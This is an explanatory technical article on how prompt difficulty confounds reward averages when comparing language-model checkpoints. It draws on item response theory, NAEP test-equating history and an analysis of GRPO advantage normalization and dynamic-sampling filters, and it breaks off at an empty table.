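# Accounting for prompt difficulty when judging whether a policy improved

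## Why an average score mixes skill with prompt difficulty

Developers of language models measure progress largely by giving a model a set of prompts, scoring each response and reporting the average. They do this once on a fixed test (a benchmark), or repeatedly during training, where the averages form a curve. The average depends on both the model's skill and the difficulty of the prompts, so it can fall while the model improves or rise while the model stays the same. Examination boards faced this problem long before AI developers did, because no two years' papers are equally hard. Researchers in educational measurement addressed it with a family of statistical models called item response theory (IRT) and with procedures for putting different exams on one scale.

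Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try out responses and giving each one a numerical *reward*. Researchers call the model a *policy* because they treat it as a rule that produces a response to each prompt. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer against a key, from a person, or from a second model. When the reward can only be 1 for success or 0 for failure, its average is the *pass rate*. A prompt with a scoring rule is what testing specialists call an *item*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the policy saved during training, and the practical question is usually whether a later checkpoint is better than an earlier one.

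### Two checkpoints, two mixes of prompts

Suppose every prompt is either easy or hard, and a later checkpoint B is more likely than an earlier checkpoint A to pass each kind.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | 80% easy, 20% hard | 40% easy, 60% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 73% | 27% | 64% | 45% |
| Checkpoint B | 82% | 38% | 73% | 55% |

Policy B scores higher than policy A on both mixes, with about 73% against 64% on the mostly easy one and 55% against about 45% on the mostly hard one. But if a developer tests A only on the easy mix and B only on the hard one, the score drops from 64% to 55%, and the policy seems to have gotten worse. This is Simpson's paradox, in which one group leads in every category but trails overall because the categories are weighted differently for each group.

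The fall of 8.5 points combines the effects of changing the checkpoint and changing the prompt mix. If the checkpoints are compared on B's mix, the change of checkpoint adds 10 points and the change of mix subtracts 18.5. If they are compared on A's mix, the change of checkpoint adds 9 points and the change of mix subtracts almost 18. The two splits differ slightly because a percentage point represents different amounts of skill at different places on the scale.

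If every prompt had a reliable "easy" or "hard" label, the developer could reweight B's results to A's mix and recover the 73%. But the difficulty of real prompts varies continuously, and a batch labeled "hard" in March may be harder than a batch with the same label in January. This is why it helps to estimate difficulty from results.

### The Rasch and 2PL models

The percentages in the table come from the simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker one number, ability (θ), and each item one number, difficulty (b), and relates them to the chance p of a pass:

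log [p / (1 − p)] = θ − b, or equally p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The left side of the first equation is the *log-odds*, or *logit*, of success. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. In the example, A has ability 0 and B has ability 0.5, and easy prompts have difficulty −1 and hard ones +1.

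Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a *discrimination* a for each item:

log [p / (1 − p)] = a(θ − b)

A policy whose skill is half a logit above an item's difficulty passes 62% of the time when a = 1, 73% when a = 2 and 56% when a = 0.5. A further extension, for multiple-choice tests, sets a minimum pass rate, since a test-taker who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing.

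*Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes a decades-old disagreement in the field over whether to use Rasch or 2PL. Under Rasch, the gap in log-odds between two models is the same on every item, so a logit of ability means the same thing throughout the test. Under 2PL, the gap is a(θ₁ − θ₂), which varies with each item's discrimination a, and the analyst sets the unit of ability by convention. One school concludes that only items that fit Rasch measure anything properly. Its opponents answer that a scale that fits the data is good enough for ranking and selection, and that dropping items to force equal discriminations discards real information. Both models put the better of two policies ahead on every item, so the choice matters less for judging whether a policy improved than for judging whether this month's gain was larger than last month's.

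### Estimating ability, and how precisely

Suppose the difficulties are already known from *calibration*, that is, from the results of a panel of other models on the same prompts. The ability of a new checkpoint then follows from its record of passes (y = 1) and failures (y = 0). The log-likelihood of that record under Rasch is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [ y(θ − b) − log(1 + exp(θ − b)) ],

with the sum running over the prompts. Its slope is Σ(y − p), the number of passes minus the number that the model predicts at ability θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which the slope is zero, which is to say the ability at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number. Applied to the example, 64% on A's mostly easy prompts gives an ability of 0, and 55% on B's mostly hard ones gives 0.5. The order comes out right, although B has the lower average.

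This estimate depends only on how many prompts the checkpoint passed, not on which ones. The Rasch model is the only model with this property among those in which the chance of success depends only on ability minus difficulty. In the 2PL model, the total has to weight each pass by the prompt's discrimination. Stanford AIMS Lab concludes that anyone who reports a plain average as a measure of ability has implicitly assumed the Rasch model and should check that it fits.

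The curvature of the log-likelihood determines how precise the ability estimate is. Each prompt contributes p(1 − p) to this curvature, and the sum of the contributions is the *Fisher information*. The standard error of the ability estimate is about one over the square root of that sum. A prompt contributes most, 0.25, when the policy has an even chance of passing it, and close to zero when the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. At a 95% pass rate, the contribution is about a fifth of the maximum. Under 2PL the contribution is a²p(1 − p), so an item with twice the discrimination contributes four times as much at the same pass rate. Because items near the test-taker's ability are the most informative, adaptive testing chooses each item to have a difficulty close to the current ability estimate.

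With 100 prompts each, the ability estimates for A and B have standard errors of about 0.23 and 0.22 logits, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.32. A true improvement of half a logit would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is easy to miss. With 1,000 prompts each, it would be about five standard errors. These figures assume the prompt difficulties are known exactly, so errors in calibrating them would add more uncertainty.

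A test-taker who passes everything or nothing has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of ability. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran into this problem with the 1984 reading data from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's survey of what schoolchildren know. Some pupils had received too few reading questions, and many had answered all of them correctly or scored below chance. Haertel (2016) recounts in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that maximum likelihood produced estimates only for a non-random part of the sample, and ETS had to replace it with a method that estimates the spread of ability in whole groups. A developer who drops prompts or models with perfect records risks the same bias.

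### What the models take for granted

A single ability has to determine how the policies rank on every prompt. If policy B has improved on policy A at mathematics but become worse at programming, whether B is better overall depends on how much weight each subject is given, and changing the mix of subjects can reverse the ranking even if difficulty stays the same. *Assumptions of the Item Scaling Models*, from NCES, the federal agency that runs NAEP, describes the usual precaution. NAEP groups its items by content area beforehand and scales each area separately.

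AI evaluators can check this assumption more directly than examiners can, because a language model that keeps no memory between queries can answer the same question twenty times independently, while a pupil would remember it. The evaluator can therefore estimate the chance of success on each prompt. If Rasch holds, the log-odds gap between two checkpoints should be the same on every prompt, up to sampling error. Cruder checks can also find faulty questions. On a sound question, models that do well on the rest of the test should do better than models that do badly on the rest. Truong and colleagues (2025), whose work Stanford AIMS Lab summarizes, used signs of this sort to search nine benchmarks for faulty questions, and in the best case human experts confirmed 42 of the 50 most suspicious ones as invalid. The causes included wrong answer keys and grading programs that did not accept "$7.00"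 for "7".

Local independence means that, once ability and difficulty are given, success on one prompt doesn't help predict success on another. Prompts that share a reading passage or a template violate this assumption, since a policy that misreads the template fails all of them. The ability estimate may still be sound, but its calculated standard error will be too small. In the extreme case, where 100 prompts form ten groups of ten and the policy passes or fails each group as a whole, the true standard error is about three times the calculated one.

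A prompt's difficulty must be the same for every policy and on every occasion. Psychometricians say an item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is easier for one group of test-takers than for another group of equal ability. A higher pass rate in one group isn't enough to show DIF, because that group may be more able. The gap must remain after the two groups are matched on ability. In Rasch terms, an item with DIF has two difficulties, one for each group.

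The groups being compared can be generations. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* takes an example from the psychometrician Rebecca Zwick, a question about acid rain that NAEP gave pupils in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The wording stayed the same, but the question became easier over those years, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. In the same way, a benchmark question becomes easier for newer models when it is in their training data.

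### Why results alone cannot separate ability from difficulty

So far the difficulties were known. Suppose now that they are not, that A has answered one set of prompts and B another, and that the sets have no prompt in common. The Rasch model contains only differences, θ − b. Choose any number c, add it to B's ability, and add it also to the difficulty of every prompt that B answered. Then

(θ_B + c) − (b + c) = θ_B − b,

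and every predicted probability is what it was before. The likelihood of the data is therefore the same for every c, and no estimation method can prefer one value to another.

In the example, B's results fit an ability of 0.5 with prompt difficulties of −1 and +1. Shifting all three values by c = −1 gives an ability of −0.5 with difficulties of −2 and 0, which fits exactly as well. A's ability is 0, so B is better than A under the first set of values and worse under the second. More data of the same kind would make the estimates of θ − b more precise but would not determine c.

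The responses form a network with a dot for each model and each prompt, and a line wherever a model has answered a prompt. Each disconnected piece of this network has its own free constant. One free constant is harmless because the scale needs an arbitrary zero point, as Celsius does. Each additional piece adds an offset between scales that the data can't determine. In the 2PL model, each piece also has a free unit of measurement, so converting between scales takes a multiplication as well as a shift.

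A shared prompt links two sets of model scores, and so does a third model that has answered prompts from both sets. Without either link, comparing the models requires an assumption, for instance that both sets of prompts are random draws from one pool.

### How examiners join tests

*Linking* means putting results from different tests on one scale. *Equating* is the strict form of linking, which makes scores on the tests interchangeable. *Educational Measurement* (2026), the handbook of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), catalogues the ways to collect data for linking. The main ones apply to models as follows.

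| Design | What supplies the link | Counterpart for AI models | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same items | Everyone takes one test | Both checkpoints answer the same prompts | The prompts and testing conditions are the same for both |
| Same test-takers | One group takes both tests | One panel of models answers both sets of prompts | The panel does not change between tests |
| Randomly equivalent groups | Chance decides who takes which test | Chance decides which prompts from one pool go to which checkpoint | The assignment is truly random and the samples are large |
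| Common anchor items | Two different groups share some items | Two sets of prompts overlap in part | The shared items are equally hard in both settings |

In the random-groups design, an examiner splits pupils at random so that any difference in average scores comes from the tests. An evaluator comparing successive checkpoints has to randomize the prompts instead, because the checkpoints are not random draws and the aim is to find out whether they differ.

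It is risky to assume that two averages come from equivalent groups. The average score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, fell for a decade after 1964, and many people took this as a sign that schools were failing. *From The NAEP Primer* (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) reports that an expert panel traced most of the decline to growth in the number of students taking the test, including more with lower verbal ability.

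When groups differ and the tests share no items, examiners sometimes use background information such as school grades instead. This works if, on each test, pupils with the same background would have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belonged to. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) examines what happens when the background variable is itself a score from tests of unequal difficulty. In the paper's simulations, the resulting error carries into the final result, and equating the background variable first reduces it.

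Separately calibrated tests are usually linked through anchor items, which appear in both tests. Suppose two teams each calibrate a test, setting zero at the average ability of their own panel of models, and the tests share three items. On the first scale the items' difficulties are −0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.1. On the second they are −1.1, −0.3 and 0.2, with a mean of −0.4. Because the items are the same, the difference of 0.5 must come from the zero points, and adding 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the second scale converts it to the first. A checkpoint with an ability of 0.2 on the second scale therefore has an ability of 0.7 on the first. This puts it ahead of an older checkpoint at 0.4 on the first scale, though it seemed to be behind before the scales were linked.

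If the third anchor leaked into the second panel's training data and its difficulty there fell from 0.2 to −1.3, the mean shift would become 1.0. Every checkpoint on the second test would then gain an extra half logit without any improvement in skill, and this error would apply to all the test's prompts, including those that never leaked. Center for Assessment (2021), a consultancy that advises American states on their tests, warns that equating applies any change in performance on the common items to all the others. It asks for enough anchors to keep the error small, and for anchors that represent the whole test.

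A partial defence is to distrust anchors that disagree with the rest. In the example, the three individual shifts are 0.5, 0.4 and 2.1, and their median is still 0.5. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe a more elaborate method used by the Duolingo English Test, whose question bank changes continually. They fit a provisional link, remove the 10% of anchors furthest from it, and fit again, up to five times, before a final fit that gives stray anchors less influence. They tried the whole procedure on four quarters of data, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. The resulting item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data, which is good evidence that linking lost little compared with pooling. However, the comparison could not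 have revealed a flaw common to most of the anchors, because it would have affected both analyses.

### Comparing checkpoints on identical prompts

The simplest remedy is to run both checkpoints on the same prompts under the same conditions and compare them prompt by prompt, which requires no scale. Under the Rasch model, the odds that B passes a given prompt divided by the odds that A passes it equal exp(θ_B − θ_A), which doesn't depend on the prompt's difficulty. In the example, this ratio is 1.65 on both easy and hard prompts.

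An evaluator can estimate the skill gap between the two checkpoints from the prompts on which they disagree. If each makes one attempt at 1,000 prompts from the mostly easy mix, B alone should pass about 231 of them and A alone about 140. On the mostly hard mix, the expected counts are 254 and 154. The ratio is about 1.65 both times, and its natural logarithm is the gap of half a logit between the checkpoints. Prompts that both checkpoints pass or both fail don't affect the estimate. The calculation treats each disagreement as a match between two players, as in the Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons. If the prompts differ in discrimination, difficulty still cancels and the same checkpoint stays ahead, but the size of its advantage varies with the prompts.

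The plain difference in pass rates depends more on the prompt mix. B leads by 9 points on one mix and by 10 on the other, but it would lead by less than one point on very easy prompts of difficulty −4, where A would pass 98.2% and B 98.9%. The difference has the right sign in each case, which is often enough for a developer who only has to decide which checkpoint to keep.

It isn't always practical to compare checkpoints on the same prompts. Sometimes the old checkpoint no longer exists, or its owner has withdrawn it. Benchmarks retire questions that have leaked or become too easy. During training, the reward at each step comes from whatever prompts that step used, and rerunning every earlier checkpoint on them takes computing time that developers would rather spend on training. Users choose what to send a deployed system, so the prompts can differ from one version to the next. And if the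 later checkpoint has trained on the prompts, they are no longer the same test for it.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP is the best-known case of a comparison that failed even though much of the material stayed the same. In its early years, the assessment reported the percentage of correct answers, first for each question and later as averages over groups of questions. After each round, it published some of the questions and wrote new ones to replace them. Haertel explains that this made it difficult to compare averages from different years. Comparing cohorts of children therefore posed the same problem as comparing the two checkpoints. ETS took over the programme in 1983 and introduced item response theory, partly to solve this problem.

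NAEP's 1986 reading results showed steep falls since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds had improved slightly. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, called the falls "unbelievable" (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, Education Week). NAEP officials asked test publishers and state agencies whether scores on other reading tests had also fallen, and they had not. NAEP held back its report on reading trends.

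ETS then looked for an error. Its technical report, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. It could not rule out that changes in the assessment process, singly or together, had lowered the results, and their effect could not be estimated from the existing data. This was an example of the identification problem, because the pupils and the conditions had changed at the same time.

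A panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department also blamed the design and administration of the test. It noted that the 1986 assessment took place 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and asked pupils more background questions, and it suggested that such changes had hurt weaker pupils most. It also thought the 1984 results might have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that Chall thought the declines were real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast, but neither side had experimental evidence to settle the question.

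NAEP ran the experiment in 1988, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to pupils of the same year. Because ability was held level, any difference in results had to come from the versions. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) reports the analysis. According to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), it found that reading proficiency had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. The much larger falls probably arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context. The report still described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP continued to leave the 1986 figures out of its trends. Chall may therefore have been right that there was a real decline, but it was small. Later summaries, including Kolen's, attribute the reported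 decline to the changed procedures more confidently than the original investigators did.

The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and NAEP followed it almost literally by separating its long-term trend assessment, which kept the old booklets and procedures, from a main assessment that could change. *Context Effects*, a page of NAEP's technical documentation, treats a question's estimated difficulty as valid only for the setting in which pupils saw it. NAEP therefore keeps questions in fixed blocks and, to measure change, presents them in identical forms with identical timing. When it has equivalent random samples of pupils, it prefers to link scales through those samples rather than through common questions.

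Screening the anchors for DIF might well have missed the 1986 fault, because such a screen detects items whose difficulty has changed relative to the others. If a new booklet makes all the old questions harder by about the same amount, none of them stands out, and the shift is indistinguishable from a fall in the pupils' ability. This shift is the constant c, and nobody could estimate it until equivalent groups of pupils had taken the two versions.

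## GRPO: scoring each answer against others to the same prompt

Prompt difficulty matters at every step of reinforcement learning, because the training program has to judge whether each response was better or worse than expected. A pass exceeds expectations by much more on a prompt that the policy nearly always fails than on one it nearly always solves. The *advantage* measures how much better or worse than expected a response was. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

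An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction from the actual reward. The critic is typically as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which removes the critic. Under GRPO, the policy answers each prompt several times, and the average reward of those answers replaces the critic's prediction.

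### From rewards to advantages

GRPO processes each prompt in four steps:

1. The policy generates a group of G responses, or *rollouts*. Common choices for G are 8 and 16.
2. A checker gives each response a reward r, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation (SD) of the group's rewards.

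The advantage of response i is therefore

A_i = (r_i − mean) / SD

If the group's pass rate is p, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Each passing response then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and each failing response has −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight:

| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
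| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

When only one of the eight responses passes, its advantage is seven times as large as each failure's and has the opposite sign, so the advantages sum to zero. When all eight pass or all eight fail, step 3 leaves only zeros, and programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, with G − 1 in place of G, as *SPPO* (2026) does. This makes the advantages about 6% smaller at G = 8.

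### What subtracting the mean removes

All responses in a group come from the same policy and answer the same prompt. In Rasch terms, θ − b is constant within the group, so differences in reward can come only from the responses. If a policy passes 73% of the time on an easy prompt and 27% on a hard one, subtracting the expected reward makes a pass worth +0.27 on the easy prompt and +0.73 on the hard one, and a failure worth −0.73 and −0.27. The average is zero on both prompts, so an easy prompt doesn't raise a response's expected score.

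Subtracting the group mean doesn't distort training. Subtracting any number that doesn't depend on the response being scored leaves the expected update unchanged. The group mean does depend slightly on that response, because it includes the response's own reward. But Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting it gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses. At G = 8, the factor is 7/8 for every response, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

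But subtracting the group's mean reward removes information about the policy's ability as well as the prompt's difficulty. The advantages in each group sum to zero throughout training. If the policy goes from four passes out of eight on a prompt to seven, the average advantage stays at zero and the advantage of a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.38. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) observed that as accuracy rose while training a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most advantages shrank toward zero, while the increasingly rare failures had large negative ones. To find out whether the policy improved, a developer has to look at the mean rewards that GRPO subtracted, and those depend on which prompts each step used.

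GRPO papers usually measure a prompt's difficulty by how often the current policy fails it, estimated from a handful of attempts. This failure rate depends on the gap between the policy's ability and the prompt's difficulty, so a "hard" prompt can become "easy" without any change to the prompt.

### How much each prompt counts

The sum of the absolute advantages in a group measures how much weight the prompt has in the update. A group contains Gp passes and G(1 − p) failures, so the total with the division is

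Gp √((1 − p)/p) + G(1 − p) √(p/(1 − p)) = 2G √(p(1 − p)),

and without the division it is

Gp(1 − p) + G(1 − p)p = 2Gp(1 − p).

| Passes out of 8 | Weight with division | Weight without division | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 5.3 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
| 2 or 6 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 or 5 | 7.7 | 3.75 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

These formulas show that two seemingly contradictory claims about GRPO are both correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives higher weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, which it calls a "question-level difficulty bias". It compares GRPO with its undivided form, and the division triples the weight of a prompt with one pass in eight but only doubles that of an evenly split one. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the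 formula 2G√(p(1 − p)) and concludes that prompts of medium difficulty dominate the update. It compares prompts within GRPO, where an evenly split prompt still has the most weight, although the division narrows its lead. A prompt with one pass in eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split prompt without the division and 66% with it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, still treats the relative claim as absolute, describing very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the one rare answer in the group, whose advantage has a magnitude of 2.65, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. But the average absolute advantage across the group is smaller, at 0.66 compared with 1.

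Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, using pass rates from 64 attempts per problem by Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the total update coming from extreme problems (pass rates below 10% or above 90%) from 13.9% to 24.7%. The share from problems with pass rates between 40% and 60% would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%. At common group sizes, the division shifts only a few percent of the training signal. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the extreme problems' share was 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it. The answers in a small group on an extreme problem often all get the same score, so the group contributes nothing with or without the division.

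### A bias or a choice of objective

Liu and colleagues say that dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias because the update no longer follows, on average, the gradient of the mean pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for large groups, the divided update instead follows the gradient of the average of 2 arcsin √p, where p is a prompt's pass rate. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 5% to 15% increases this objective about 1.7 times as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. Dividing by the variance instead would give an objective close to the average log-odds.

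| Divisor | Quantity averaged over prompts | Weight on a small gain in pass rate | Weight on a small gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| Standard deviation | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | √(p(1 − p)) |
| Variance | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of p(1 − p), because a small rise in log-odds raises the pass rate by p(1 − p) times as much. *DisCO* (2025) objects that the undivided form still has a difficulty bias, because it weights questions by this same factor. The undivided form does have that bias if gains are counted in log-odds, but it treats all prompts equally if they are counted in percentage points, and no divisor is neutral on both scales.

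Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate, and they expect the best choice to depend on context. All of them reach their maximum when the policy passes every prompt every time, so a policy flexible enough to do that would get the same result with any of them. The divisor affects which prompts improve first, so it changes the result if training stops early or the policy can't learn every prompt. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of 6,000 prompts reached a pass rate of 99% with the divisor and 88% without it after 150 steps. Some of that difference may be due to step size, because the divisor is at most 0.5 and so at least doubles every update unless the learning rate is lowered to match. Each simulated prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one couldn't affect another.

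The argument from a shared maximum fails when no response can succeed reliably. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studies models trained to predict the probability of partly random outcomes. GRPO made these models extremely overconfident, while PPO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation of rewards left them well calibrated. It is therefore correct to call the effect of the division a bias on such tasks.

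On mathematics problems, the evidence for dropping the division by the standard deviation is weaker. Liu and colleagues named their version without it Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length, which had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. Removing the length division would be expected to shorten wrong answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation.

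In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the division by each prompt's standard deviation. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the slope of a prompt's pass rate p changes slowly where the variance p(1 − p) is small. Larger steps are therefore safe there, and the division produces them. In their experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better with this division than with no division or with a single divisor for all prompts. The three methods were statistically indistinguishable in a model with 7 billion parameters.

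Papers still differ on whether to keep the division. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, drop it and report better results. *ReAPO* (2026) keeps it, arguing that it changes the size of each prompt's update but not its direction. That is true for each prompt separately, but rescaling the prompts' updates by different amounts can change the direction of the combined update. For tasks with reliable right-or-wrong scoring, favoring hard prompts is best seen as a choice of objective. A developer whose goal is the average pass rate has a reason to leave the division out, though experiments so far don't show that the division lowers accuracy much.

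### Weighting prompts by difficulty on purpose

Yu and colleagues deliberately weighted prompts by difficulty. In one version, they multiplied GRPO's advantages by 0.5/√p, which makes a prompt's total weight G√(1 − p) and so favors hard prompts. In another, they multiplied by 0.5/√(1 − p), which favors easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with groups of eight answers. The hard-focused version did best on AIME 2025, a difficult competition exam, while the easy-focused version was slightly ahead on two easier tests when the model had one attempt per question. The easy-focused version improved faster early in training but the hard-focused version did better later, so Yu and colleagues propose shifting the weight from easy to hard prompts as training proceeds.

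Other methods replace the standard deviation with a different weighting. *Unlocking the Potential of Difficulty Prior in RL-based Multimodal Reasoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the undivided advantage by a weight that rises as the group's pass rate falls. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the advantage by the number of correct answers in the group. With rewards of 0 and 1, a prompt's total weight is then 2(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. For a group of eight answers, that is 1.75 with one correct, 1 with four and 0.25 with seven. This gives hard prompts more weight than easy ones, which neither GRPO nor Dr. GRPO does.

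Bian and colleagues compared this divisor with GRPO's in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while also rewarding short answers. The results were mixed:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with GRPO's divisor | Accuracy with the correct-answer count |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 63.5% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Minerva Math | 22.9% | 29.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 43.5% | 43.0% |

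The new divisor did worse on AIME 2024. Extra weight on hard problems might have been expected to help there, since the untrained model scored lower only on Minerva Math. The model trained with the new divisor also gave much shorter answers, at about 5,400 tokens (word fragments) against 8,700, and the lost reasoning may explain the lower score.

No weighting scheme of this kind can help on a prompt where every response fails, because it multiplies advantages that are all zero. If the policy passes a prompt 1% of the time, a group of eight has only a 7.7% chance of containing a success. When there is one, the entire positive part of the update comes from a single response. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that this makes the update noisy, and a larger weight would amplify the noise.

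Zhou and colleagues therefore focus training on prompts that are difficult but solvable. They weight each question by its failure rate and the policy's confidence in its answers, then generate new responses for the highest-valued questions. They report higher accuracy than GRPO across twelve benchmarks, but because the method changes both the weights and the number of attempts, the gains can't be attributed to the weights alone.

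### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If a prompt has pass rate p, the G answers in its group are all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math this would happen to 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64. Some training programs discard these groups and sample replacements. This practice, called dynamic sampling, also changes what the reward curve measures.

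A group whose answers are all wrong can harm training if the reward has a second component. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four get a bonus of 0.01 for brevity. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.005, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. In a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, the right ones would also get +1 and the wrong ones −1. *EFRame* (2025) warns of this effect and uses rewards of only 0 and 1 where possible.

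*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) recovers a signal from such groups by using results from earlier prompts. It clusters prompts by meaning and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline for a new group is a weighted average of the cluster's mean and the group's own mean, and the method blends the variances in the same way. The cluster's weight is exp(−SE/T), where SE estimates the standard error of the cluster's mean and T is a constant, so the cluster counts for more when its mean is known more precisely.

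For example, suppose the cluster's mean reward is 0.25 and its weight is 0.5. If all eight answers fail, the baseline is 0.125 and the blended standard deviation is 0.31, so each answer gets an advantage of −0.41. If all eight pass, the baseline is 0.625 and each gets +1.22. The advantages no longer sum to zero, and a positive average can mean either that the policy has improved on its past performance or that the prompt is easier than others in its cluster. We can't tell which from one group's results. This matters less for training than for measurement, because a misjudged baseline mostly adds noise to training. Still, Chang and colleagues don't assume that their estimate is unbiased.

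They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight responses per prompt and averaged six mathematics scores. BV-Blend reached 51.7%, against 45.5% for GRPO. A version that always gave the history half the weight scored 43.7%, worse than GRPO, which uses no history. At the update rate they report, 90% of a cluster's stored mean comes from the latest batch that included the cluster, which keeps the baseline close to the policy's current ability. If the policy has had almost no success anywhere in a cluster, the cluster's mean is also close to zero, so a group of eight failures still provides very little signal.

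## Reward curves in training runs whose prompts change

Training programs log the mean reward of every batch, and developers watch the resulting curve to see whether a run is working. If the program draws its prompts at random from one pool, batches differ in difficulty only by chance, so a lasting rise in the curve means the policy has improved on that pool.

Many programs instead choose prompts according to how well the policy is doing. A *curriculum*, for example, starts with easy prompts and moves to harder ones. If difficulty rises exactly as fast as ability, θ − b stays constant and the reward curve is flat. If both rise from 0 to 2 logits, the logged pass rate stays at 50%, although the policy's pass rate on prompts of difficulty 0 rises from 50% to 88%.

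### Filters that discard solved and unsolved prompts

A group whose answers all get the same reward provides no learning signal in GRPO, so some programs use dynamic sampling to replace such groups. *FADE* (Duncun, Ellison and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice in DAPO, an open-source training system. With groups of eight answers, every remaining group has between one and seven passes, so a mean reward logged after the filter must lie between 12.5% and 87.5%.

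For a prompt with pass rate p, the expected reward in surviving groups is

(p − p⁸) / (1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸).

The filtered reward is 13% when the true pass rate is 1%, and 15% when it is 5%. A fivefold improvement in the pass rate on a hard prompt therefore raises its filtered reward by about two percentage points.

The filter also changes how much each kind of prompt contributes. Suppose half the prompts in a pool have difficulty −2 and the other half have difficulty +3, and the policy's ability rises from 0 to 2.

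| | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
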